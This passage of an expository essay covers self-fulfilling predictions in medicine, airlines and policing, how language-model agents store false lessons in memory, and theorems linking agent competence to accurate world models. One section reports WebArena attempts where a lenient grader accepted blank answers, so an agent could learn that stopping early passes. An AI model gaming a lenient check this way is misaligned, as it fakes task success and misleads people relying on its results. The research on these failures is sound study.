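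Such a model might have become very inaccurate if a hospital had used it. Suppose that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20 per cent die at home, and that the hospital admits anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 10 per cent. If the model forecasts 5 per cent, the hospital sends them home and 20 per cent die. Retraining raises the forecast to 20 per cent, so the hospital admits them and the death rate returns to 5 per cent. No forecast can come true, because a forecast of 10 per cent or less leads to a death rate of 20 per cent, and a higher one leads to a rate of 5 per cent. In 1954, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that some public forecast will come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Here the death rate instead jumps at the admission cut-off. Monitoring would reveal the error, but only after patients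 had died.

### The airline spiral

Airlines hold some seats back for late customers who will pay the full fare. The number they hold back is the *protection level*. If the full fare is 1 and the discount fare is 0.7, the airline following a standard rule protects a seat as long as the seat has at least a 70 per cent chance of selling at full fare.

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, study an airline that makes wrong assumptions about its customers. Some customers would pay the full fare but buy a discount ticket if they can get one. If the airline overlooks them and offers more discount seats, it sells fewer full-fare tickets. It then concludes that few people want full-fare tickets and reserves fewer full-fare seats on the next flight.

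An extended abstract with the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), gives an example with a 100-seat plane. On average, 50 customers who will buy only discount tickets arrive first, then 50 flexible customers, then 50 who will buy only full-fare tickets. The airline believes that 75 discount customers arrive first, followed by 75 full-fare customers. The best protection level is 95, which earns about 96.5 per flight. The level calculated from the airline's model is 70, which earns about 91.

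Updating makes this fairly small error much worse. With 70 seats protected, the 30 discount seats sell out early, and full-fare sales cannot exceed 70 because the plane is then full. The airline treats sales as demand, so it never sees demand above 70. If 70 were the right level, demand should exceed it on most flights, so the sales figures seem to justify a lower level. The airline lowers it, and the same thing happens again. Once the level falls below about 50, flexible customers start buying discount seats and full-fare sales shrink further. In simulations that began with all 100 seats protected, the level fell to zero, the worst possible level, where the airline earns only about 71 per flight.

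This airline would have avoided the spiral if it had also counted the people who wanted a full-fare ticket after the plane was full. It would have seen about 100 full-fare customers per flight and raised the level to about 95, still without knowing that flexible customers existed. But Kleywegt and colleagues warn that the spiral can occur even when sales figures include unmet demand.

Their evidence comes from theory and simulation. They note that some people in the industry know about the effect, but they give no measurements from a real airline.

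### Patrols and crime records

Police find crime where they patrol, so a program that sends patrols to areas with many recorded crimes helps to produce the data it relies on. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a police force with one officer and two areas, each represented by a colour. Each morning the officer draws a ball from an urn, patrols the area that matches its colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour. Patrols in this model affect how much crime the police record, but not how much occurs.

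When the two areas have equal crime rates, each area's long-run share of patrols depends on chance and on the starting numbers. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every division of patrols is equally likely, and the police never learn that the areas are the same. If patrols find crime on 10 per cent of visits to one area and 11 per cent of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets almost all the patrols. Its small advantage compounds because extra patrols there produce extra records, which attract more patrols.

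Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with crime records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. For the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the estimates justified sending 56.7 per cent of patrols to the busier one, but the urn model sent all of them there.

Crimes that residents report can limit the runaway effect, because people report them whether or not an officer is nearby. With equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, the researchers' formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60 per cent of patrols, which is much closer to the correct share. But in their simulation of PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police used, the program remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

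Their correction discards some of the discovered crimes. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one area, the program ignores 90 per cent of the crimes patrols find there and 10 per cent of those they find in the other area. New records then enter at rates proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 in one area and 0.1 × 0.9 in the other, so the difference in patrols cancels out. The correction brought the simulated forecasts close to the correct shares. It assumes that patrols are equally good at finding crime in both areas, which may not be true of real patrols. Like the airline results, these results come from theory and simulation. The Oakland records are real, but the patrols were simulated, so they are not evidence of what happened when a police force used the program.

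### Predictions that harm patients and stay accurate

The asthma model would have become less accurate if a hospital had used it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a harmful model can also become more accurate once it is in use.

In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its dying patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest. The model learns from past records that patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so the centre stops treating patients with fast-growing ones. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now withholding it from the patients it would help most.

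Suppose, for illustration, that the centre has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When it treats everyone, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, the slow group would do equally well, but only 20 of the fast group would survive. After the centre adopts the model, 20 more patients die within six months, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the extra deaths are among patients the model had already predicted would do badly.

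A useful model can lose accuracy for the same reason. Suppose a model predicts a heart-attack risk of 30 per cent for 1,000 untreated people and 10 per cent for another 1,000. Doctors then give only the first group a preventive drug, which halves their risk. The drug prevents 150 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. Someone who monitored only the AUC might withdraw the model.

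Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means when a model divides patients into two groups, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
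| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

One therefore cannot interpret a rise in AUC without knowing what doctors did before. In the numerical experiment, harmful models with a rising AUC appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and some of the increases exceeded 0.1. The experiment used made-up populations, so it shows that the problem can occur under ordinary conditions but not how often it does.

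Another common check is calibration. In a well-calibrated model, for example, 40 per cent of patients with a 40 per cent forecast survive. The radiotherapy model fails this check after deployment, because it predicts 40 survivors in the fast group and only 20 survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. A loss of calibration therefore shows that something changed, but not whether patients benefited or were harmed. The usual response is to retrain the model. The radiotherapy model would then predict 20 survivors in the fast group, the centre would still refuse to treat them, and 20 would survive. The model would still be harmful, even though it would be calibrated again, more discriminating than before, and performatively stable.

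*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical case. A hospital withholds ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. This rules out certain transplant patients with severe lung failure, whose survival may then get worse. If the machines later improve enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that such predictions obstruct learning even when they don't change the outcome, because an untreated patient who would have died anyway leaves the same record as one whom treatment would have saved.

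### What a randomised comparison adds

To find out whether a model helps, one needs

average outcome with the model in use − average outcome without it

for comparable people over the same period. Accuracy before deployment describes how well the model predicts outcomes under the old practice, and accuracy afterwards describes how well it predicts them under the new one. Neither measures the difference in outcomes. The theory of performative prediction has the same gap. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) observes that Perdomo and colleagues' framework compares deployed models with one another but includes no case in which nobody deploys a model, so it can't define the effect of deployment.

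Comparing survival before and after deployment comes closer to measuring the model's effect, but a hospital may introduce a new drug or change another policy in the same year. In a preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to a random selection of care-givers and not to the others. New drugs and general trends then affect both groups alike. In the radiotherapy example, about 50 per cent of patients would survive for six months at clinics without the model and 40 per cent at clinics with it. A trial would need nearly 400 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, and more if patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes.

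Online services can run such experiments more easily. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a randomised experiment that used a browser extension to measure how much a search engine can steer its users. The experiment provides field evidence that predictions influence behaviour, but it does not show that a search engine has a false model of its users.

A trial measures the effect of using a model but does not explain it. If the radiotherapy model did badly, the centre would still have to discover that tumour growth was a poor guide to who needed treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest building models that predict what would happen to a patient under each treatment, instead of what usually happens to similar patients. Such models need information about the effects of treatment, and Caruana and colleagues caution that randomising patients' care to collect it is usually unethical. A trial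 that randomises access to a model is easier to defend, because doctors still choose the treatment. But it would have been a bad way to discover the asthma rule, because it could have detected the harm only after asthmatic patients were sent home. The researchers found the rule without sending patients home because one of their programs produced it in a form that a doctor could read and question.

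## How language model agents write wrong lessons into memory

Like the program that exposed the asthma rule, language model agents record what they learn in a form people can read. They write notes about their own work, but usually act on them before anyone else has read them.

Many language model agents learn without changing their weights. After a task, the agent writes down what it takes the lesson to be, and it reads some of these notes before later tasks. The notes are its *experience memory*. Reward usually shifts a habit gradually, over many episodes, but an agent with a memory can turn a single episode into a rule and follow it on the next task.

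### From an episode to a lesson

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple memory design for language model agents. Before a task, the agent searches its memory for lessons from similar tasks and adds them to its instructions. After the task, a language model reads the record of the attempt and labels it a success or a failure, without seeing the correct answer. The model is then told to extract a strategy from an attempt labelled a success, or to work out why an attempt labelled a failure went wrong and how to prevent it. The agent adds the new lessons to its memory and never merges or removes old ones. On WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites such as an online shop, this memory raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent.

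If the delivery robot kept such a memory, it could go wrong at four points. It might record a trip as a success even though it left the parcel on the wrong floor. It might wrongly credit the beep for opening the door. It might write "beep at closed doors" when its evidence came from only one door. Or it might retrieve a lesson about that door while waiting for a lift.

Wrong labels are common. On WebArena's shopping tasks, the model that labelled attempts as successes or failures was right 72.7 per cent of the time. If an agent succeeds on half its tasks and the judge errs equally often in both directions, more than a quarter of the attempts labelled as successes are failures. Yet when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies from 70 to 90 per cent, the agent did about equally well with all of them, and slightly better with perfect labels.

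People can find mistakes about causes and scope by reading the lessons. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that the same model had already failed three times. The agents learned only from failed attempts and got no feedback on the outcome. The researchers then traced by hand how each attempt became a lesson. The table shows the percentage of lessons with each error in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. One lesson can contain several errors. Evo-Harness is another system for storing lessons.

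| Error | Example from the study | Qwen3.5-27B, ReasoningBank | Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits a step that contributed to the failure | Praises an exhaustive search that used up the budget | 41.3 | 29.9 | 21.2 |
| Blames the wrong cause | Takes filters on the wrong page as proof of reaching the right one | 46.5 | 38.6 | 31.0 |
| Drops a condition or adds certainty | Turns "go back before a new search" into "always go back" | 32.6 | 31.5 | 25.7 |
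| Gives harmful instructions | Advises giving up after three failed explanations, although repairs remain possible | 35.5 | 36.2 | 23.9 |

These rates come from hard tasks without feedback, so they are probably higher than in ordinary use. The stronger model made fewer errors of every kind, but it still gave the wrong cause in almost a third of its lessons.

A lesson can also be correct for the task it came from but wrong for others. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) added lessons to an agent's memory and compared its scores with and without them. Many lessons helped on tasks similar to the original task but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Broad, vague lessons did the most harm, both on these look-alikes and on tasks the agent could already do. Keeping only the lessons that improved performance on the original task didn't solve the problem, and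 errors still built up as the agent stored more lessons. Some harmful lessons contained a valid rule that became useful again once the researchers narrowed its scope.

*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a long series of coding tasks with several kinds of memory. One of them, ReasoningBank, helped at first, but eventually the model did worse with it than with no memory at all. After 400 tasks, ReasoningBank held 665 lessons. Useful lessons may have been harder to find among so many, or the agent may have kept retrieving misleading ones. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

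### Chance failures and lucky successes

Failed and successful attempts usually differ in more than their results. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) held the decision fixed and assigned the result. The study uses 256 invented worlds. Each has a routine job, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that can do it at the same cost. A log gives each tool's record over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded in 80 to 93 per cent of its runs and the worse one in 50 to 70 per cent.

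A script supplied the previous run, in which an agent used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary fault. A language model read this run and wrote a lesson, following ReasoningBank's instructions with two small wording changes. A new session of the same model then received the log, the result of the previous run and one note, and named the tool it would call first in the next run. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan, then collected 90,084 valid answers from eleven models on 9 October 2026.

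This table shows how often the models named the worse tool.

| Previous run | With the lesson from that run | With the lesson from the opposite result | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Better tool failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded by luck | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

News of a failure might change a model's choice even without a lesson. Nakayashiki therefore measured how much more the choice depended on the result when the model had the lesson than when it had the irrelevant note. For the better tool, this difference is

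(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

with a 95 per cent interval from 9.7 to 12.6. For a lucky success of the worse tool, it is

(0.4 − 0.0) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2 percentage points

or +0.002 as a proportion, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5 points.

In one world, the better backup tool had worked in 309 of 365 runs (84.7 per cent) and the worse one in 196 (53.7 per cent). Another failure would lower the better tool's rate only to 84.4 per cent. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson with the sensible advice to try the other tool in the same run if the first one fails. The new session already had every observation in the lesson, but it used the advice to justify starting the next run with the worse tool. Two other published examples went wrong in the same way, though Nakayashiki did not measure how common this was. In a comparable case, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "One failure is expected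 variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and kept the better tool.

Models differed widely in how often a lesson they wrote after a chance failure led them to use the worse tool. This happened in 39.1 per cent of cases for Qwen 3.8 Max and 27.7 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but never for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. Models that resisted a direct instruction could still be misled by their own lessons. When the note simply told the model to use the worse tool first, Kimi K3 never obeyed and Grok 4.7 obeyed 4 times in 1,024, but their own lessons from a chance failure led them to the worse tool in 12.5 and 10.5 per cent of cases, respectively.

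Some of these switches may have been reasonable. In half the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events, and the effect was 4.2 points. In the other half, the effect was 18.1 points, but a recent failure there could have been a sign of a continuing fault. When the same lesson followed a success of the better tool rather than a failure, the models chose the worse tool only 0.2 per cent of the time.

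### Is success the main source of error?

In this experiment, bad luck misled the models but good luck hardly did, which counts against the idea that success is the main way false lessons get into memory. Part of the reason may be ReasoningBank's failure instruction, which asks the model to "reflect and think why the trajectory failed" and so assumes that the agent did something wrong. When Nakayashiki added three sentences asking the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, the rate after a chance failure fell from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent. Using one instruction for both successes and failures, and allowing the model to recommend no change, lowered it to 3.1 per cent. Neither change helped Mistral Large 4 much. The changes might also make an agent slower to notice a tool that had really broken, which the study couldn't show because none of its failures came from one.

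The models could also easily discount the lucky successes because they had a long log in which the other tool did better. The robot at the door has no such log of silent approaches. The models had to judge which tool worked more often, and the study did not test whether a model invents a false reason for something that works reliably. The script also gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one, so the two kinds of run differed in more than the quality of the chosen tool. Each model read only one lesson, once, and a small effect could grow if an agent wrote a similar lesson after every success.

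A failure can also cause an error that ordinary successes then help to preserve. Suppose an agent without the log abandons the better backup tool after a chance failure. The worse tool then works in 54 per cent of its runs, and the agent, like the quitters who gave up on the better option, collects no more evidence about the tool it left.

### Deleting a belief

When a belief is in a text file, an experimenter can delete it and see what changes. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, did this with agents left on a simulated island. Each agent was a coding assistant, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, with no assigned task and a body that could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour its session and the island reset, but its memory files remained. Thirteen agents spent 30 hours there and then took four one-hour tests. Another thirteen agents, with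 empty memories, took the same tests.

Experience generally helped. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. But they were no better at building a tall tower, and two of them managed only 4 blocks, fewer than any newcomer. One of the weakest builders, agent 7, had wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. The researchers erased every mention of this belief and ran the edited and original versions of the agent five times each. The edited version built significantly taller towers.

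Deleting true knowledge had equally specific effects. Agent 2 had learned that throwing a rock hard enough creates extra blocks. Without those notes, it built an average of two five-block towers instead of six, and its other scores stayed the same. Agent 1 knew that a block flies higher if the thrower jumps first. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the highest point. But it got more objects up there in a different test, probably because it went back to carrying and placing them. So a true lesson can also keep an agent from using a better method.

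The edit to agent 7 is good evidence that a written false belief can hurt performance, but it doesn't show that success created or strengthened the belief. An agent that follows such a note would place few blocks, so it would have little chance to find out that placing works. Agents on the island did sometimes recheck old notes, though. Agent 9 had recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed, but it later tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock to reach the highest point.

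Other experiments suggest that agents often ignore the content of their lessons. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the memories of four systems, including ReasoningBank. Agents did much worse when the researchers scrambled or replaced full records of earlier attempts. But success rates barely changed when they corrupted ReasoningBank's short lessons or replaced them with meaningless symbols. Success rates did fall when they removed the lessons altogether, so having some text in memory seemed to matter more than its meaning. The researchers attribute this to vague lessons, models' preference for information in the immediate context, and tasks that models can do with what they already know.

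This gives a less reassuring explanation of why inaccurate labels did ReasoningBank so little harm. If the agent barely used the content of its lessons, their accuracy would matter little. The notes on the island, by contrast, contained specific facts about an invented world, which the model could not have learned in training. False lessons may do the most damage in unfamiliar environments like this, where an agent also has the most to gain from memory.

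### Testing a lesson before storing it

Tang and colleagues propose treating each lesson as a hypothesis. The agent states when the lesson applies, what it should do differently, what should happen as a result and how to check. It then adopts the lesson temporarily and works through three sets of test tasks. The first set measures the gain on tasks where the lesson should help:

gain = average of (score with the lesson − score without it)

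The second set contains counterexamples, such as look-alike tasks, and measures how often the lesson fails. The third measures how much the lesson damages performance on tasks the agent could already do. The system stores the lesson only if the gain is high enough and the failures and damage are low enough. If the lesson is useful but its failures cluster in one kind of situation, the system narrows the lesson's scope once and tests it again. Otherwise it rejects the lesson.

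This procedure would probably reject the robot's lesson about beeping, because comparing runs with and without the lesson provides evidence that the robot never collects by itself. A robot without the lesson would approach some doors silently, and they would open just as often, so the gain would be zero.

The system succeeded on 39.8 per cent of WebArena tasks, and 3.6 per cent of the lessons it stored were harmful. But it needs tasks whose results a program can check, and it catches only the errors that its tests expose. For example, Opus 4.7's theory of what a click does in ka59 would pass if every test level resembled the first.

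Song and colleagues built Hippo to find attempts that succeeded for the wrong reasons. The agent tries each task eight times, and a language model judges whether each success was genuine or a fluke. Failures and flukes both prompt a written reflection. The system then compares the attempts to find which decisions led to the different outcomes. It checks the resulting lesson against its existing ones and replaces any that conflict with it.

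The official grader accepted 7,937 WebArena attempts, and the judge marked 412 of them, about 5 per cent, as flukes. In 345 of these, the agent gave no final answer. One agent looked at a list of projects, stopped before finishing its check, and returned nothing. The grader accepted the blank because the expected answer was "N/A". An agent that learned from this episode could conclude that stopping early works. Because most of the flukes reflect a lenient grader more than a wrong theory of the website, the 5 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often agents succeed with false world models.

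The judge was fairly reliable. Human reviewers checked 200 accepted attempts, half of which the judge had marked as flukes, and reached a clear verdict on 194. They confirmed 86 of the 94 marked flukes on which they reached a verdict, and found 3 more flukes among the 100 attempts the judge had marked as genuine. Replacing the judge with plain success and failure labels lowered success rates by 1.8 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the website. This also removed the judge's written diagnoses of failures, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of fluke detection alone. On WebArena, the judge also had access to the official result and the reference answer, which would rarely be available to an agent in real use.

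Comparing attempts made a larger difference. GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 64.2 per cent with no memory and 61.3 per cent with a memory built from separate summaries of each attempt. Lessons drawn from comparing the attempts raised the rate to 70.1 per cent, and replacing outdated lessons raised it to 72.9 per cent. Letting the model rewrite its old lessons freely lowered it to 54.6 per cent.

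Correct lessons can still fail to help on new tasks. In the study of agents that learned only from failures, Zhao and colleagues also tested keeping only the lessons they had checked by hand. In all five combinations of agent and test, these lessons modestly helped agents repair the tasks that the lessons came from. On new tasks, four of the five combinations did no better than without lessons, because the advice was too specific to the original task. Lessons from successful attempts carried over better, so an agent that discarded its successes to avoid superstition would lose some of its most useful lessons.

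### Forgetting that looks like a false belief

An agent may also repeat a mistake because it has lost what it learned. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3. The official test setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving its moves and brief notes but not the plans and insights behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history so the model can continue from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed level 1 on the official leaderboard.

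This suggests that models sometimes seemed to cling to false theories because they had forgotten the evidence against them. A model might disprove a theory in its private reasoning, lose that reasoning, and then see only an earlier note that states the theory as fact. Forgetting is also a simple explanation for why GPT-5.5, in the replays that ARC Prize reviewed in May, kept reopening questions it had already considered.

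This explanation fits Opus 4.7's run in ka59 less well, since Opus kept much the same idea from one level to the next. Opus's notes could have preserved the idea without the doubts, but OpenAI did not test Opus. OpenAI also reported the combined effect of two changes on scores, and did not measure how often the model held a false theory under either setup.

Even GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, scores far lower when it has to rely on its own notes. The gap was widest at low reasoning effort, where ARC Prize measured 17.5 per cent with notes alone and 98.0 per cent with preserved reasoning and compaction. Rerunning Opus 4.7 on ka59 with its reasoning preserved would help show whether it had forgotten the evidence against its theory or had never taken that evidence into account.

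## When success does show that a model is right

The robot at the door, the overconfident agent and Opus 4.7 in ka59 each succeeded at a narrow task. One could object that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks must have a largely correct model, and that errors that never affect its success do not matter.

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made an early form of this argument in 1970 with their "good regulator" theorem, published as *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They proved less than the title suggests. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem shows only that some best controller always responds to a given state in the same way. That controller may even respond to every state in the same way. Newer theorems do connect success to a correct model, but only for certain kinds of success.

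### Coping with changed conditions

Richens and Everitt studied agents that keep doing well when their environment is changed. *Regret* is the difference between an agent's average payoff and the best possible average payoff. If regret stays low under a wide enough range of changes, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the payoff. A causal model describes what affects what, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict the effects of a change. The reconstruction is exact when regret is zero, and its error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small.

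Suppose a dispatcher can send a parcel by robot, which has to pass through an automatic door, or by porter. A delivery by robot is worth 1 point, and one by the slower porter is worth 0.5. We tell the dispatcher that a technician may switch off the door's sensor that day, and we vary the probability. If the dispatcher changes to the porter once this probability passes 49 per cent, it must expect the door to open 98 per cent of the time when the sensor is on, because 0.51 × 0.98 is about 0.5. Next we tell it that the sensor is on but the robot's speaker is off. A dispatcher that believes the robot's beep opens the door calls the porter and loses 0.48 points per parcel. A dispatcher with low regret under both changes can't hold that belief.

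The proof works by mixing changes in different proportions and finding where the best decision flips. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a new ward and must, without experimenting, correctly assess patients who have had an unfamiliar treatment. The pneumonia model with the asthma rule would fail such a test.

The theorem has strong assumptions. The agent must do well under every change of this type to every relevant part of the environment, and under every mixture of such changes. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the theorem excludes a few finely balanced environments. The agent's decision also can't influence the payoff by changing the environment. This condition suits forecasts and diagnoses but excludes a robot whose beep might open a door. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to hold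 without this last restriction, but they have not proved it.

### Reaching long goals

An agent can also reveal what it knows by pursuing many goals in an unchanging environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider goals made up of steps, such as going to the door, approaching it silently and seeing it open. A goal may allow alternative sequences of steps, and completing any one of them achieves it. The goal's *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence.

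Suppose an agent achieves every goal of depth n or less with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability, so that δ is its failure rate relative to a perfect agent. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, one can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

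for any n above 1. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, at least two actions, rules that never change, and a way to get from any state to any other. The agent must also see the whole state and choose without randomness.

The bound depends on the product of goal length and competence, so one can make up for the other. An agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 401 has the same error bound as a perfect agent at depth 41. Making goals four times as long roughly halves the permitted error. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, with one part proportional to δ/√n and another to 1/n. But the bound is weak for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of 0.015 for an event with a probability of 0.01, so the agent's choices may be consistent with the event never happening.

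The recovery procedure works by offering the agent a choice. Take the door with the worn sensor, which opens on 6 approaches in 10, and give a robot these alternatives:

- turn left, then approach the door silently 20 times and see it open at most k times;
- turn right, then approach the door silently 20 times and see it open more than k times.

The robot commits itself with its first move. Both options have a depth of 41, with one step for the turn and two for each approach. When k is 0, turning right is almost certain to work, and as k rises, turning left becomes more likely to work. Turning left works 40 per cent of the time when k is 11 and 58 per cent when k is 12. A perfect robot therefore switches to turning left at 12, and 12/20 gives the correct rate of 0.6. A robot with δ = 0.4 may choose the worse option if that option's chance of success is at least 0.6 times that of the better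 one. It could switch at 11, 12 or 13, which gives an estimate between 0.55 and 0.65.

A robot that thinks the door almost never opens without a beep would turn left even when k is 0. It would then succeed only if the door stayed shut 20 times in a row, and the chance of that is about 1 in 90 million. The theorem shows that a robot competent at such choices can't hold this belief, but the delivery robot has never faced such a choice.

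The theorem that Richens and colleagues proved doesn't show that the agent uses the encoded model to plan. They wanted to recover the true probabilities, but they note that the same procedure recovers an agent's own beliefs, true or false, if the agent acts almost optimally according to them. For the delivery robot, the procedure would return zero as the chance of a silent opening, revealing an error that can't be found from the delivery log.

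An agent that cares only about the next step can succeed without an accurate model. To make the door open now, it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If beeping and silence work equally well, always beeping is optimal whether the door opens 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect one-step agent do not narrow down any individual transition probability.

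They also tested a simplified procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell from 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10 to 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200 or more. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the procedure still worked well on average. Because these agents planned with an explicit model, the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model that exists, but the claim that competent agents must have one rests on the proof.

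*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. In the second case, the goals must still refer to the true state. If they refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The robot can't see the sensor, so it could learn exactly when doors open, achieve every goal about open doors, and never find out that a sensor opens them.

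### Competence in some places only

Real agents are good at some things and bad at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent which chooses actions based on its current state and goal cannot keep its relative failure rate below any fixed limit at every depth. Small shortfalls multiply over successive steps, so an agent that is 1 per cent less likely than a perfect one to get through each step is 63 per cent less likely to get through 100 of them.

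Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. They offer the agent choices about that transition and check whether the true probability lies in the range its choices imply. If it does, the recovered estimate is wrong by at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

for δ below 0.5. In a maze with 625 cells, they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed this check, and the agent took a nearly optimal route to both. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent often got stuck going round in loops. The check requires the true probability, from a simulator or from records, so it is useful mainly to an auditor who already knows the environment well.

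Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent performs badly, one can always construct a false model under which its behaviour looks almost optimal. For example, an observer who sees the robot turn back whenever its speaker fails might conclude that the building's doors need a beep to open, in which case turning back would be the right thing to do.

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, extend the 2025 theorem to partial models. Their result covers only *afforded* actions, those that reliably do what the agent intends in a given state, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. It also tolerates some failures. Suppose the agent's chance of success falls more than ζ below the best possible on at most a share q of tasks of depth n. For an afforded action, the probability that the recovered estimate is wrong by φ + ε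 or more is at most

ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ), where φ = ½√((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(q(1 − q))

With n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and q = 0.05, the estimate has less than a 3 per cent chance of being off by more than about 0.11. This result fits the delivery robot fairly well, since its model of what happens when it beeps is accurate. But the proof assumes that failing at one task doesn't make the agent more likely to fail at another. False beliefs tend to break that assumption. For example, a robot that believes doors stay shut when it is silent will fail at every task that requires silence.

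### False models that plan perfectly

Designers sometimes want a model that is wrong about most things. Predicting everything takes capacity that a program could spend on what affects its decisions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define exactly how wrong such a model can be. Many reinforcement learning programs plan by giving each state a value, which estimates the total reward the agent can expect from there on. They improve the estimate with the update

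new value of a state = average of (reward + γ × value of the next state)

where γ discounts later rewards. The average runs over the actions that the policy takes and the next states that the model predicts. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same updates for every combination of the two.

For example, the robot's model might predict that the robot always reaches the north lift after the door, when the crowd actually pushes it to the south lift half the time. If a parcel is worth 5 points at either lift, the false model and the true one produce the same update. If the next parcel is worth 8 points at the north lift and 2 at the south, the false model predicts 8 points, but the true average is 5.

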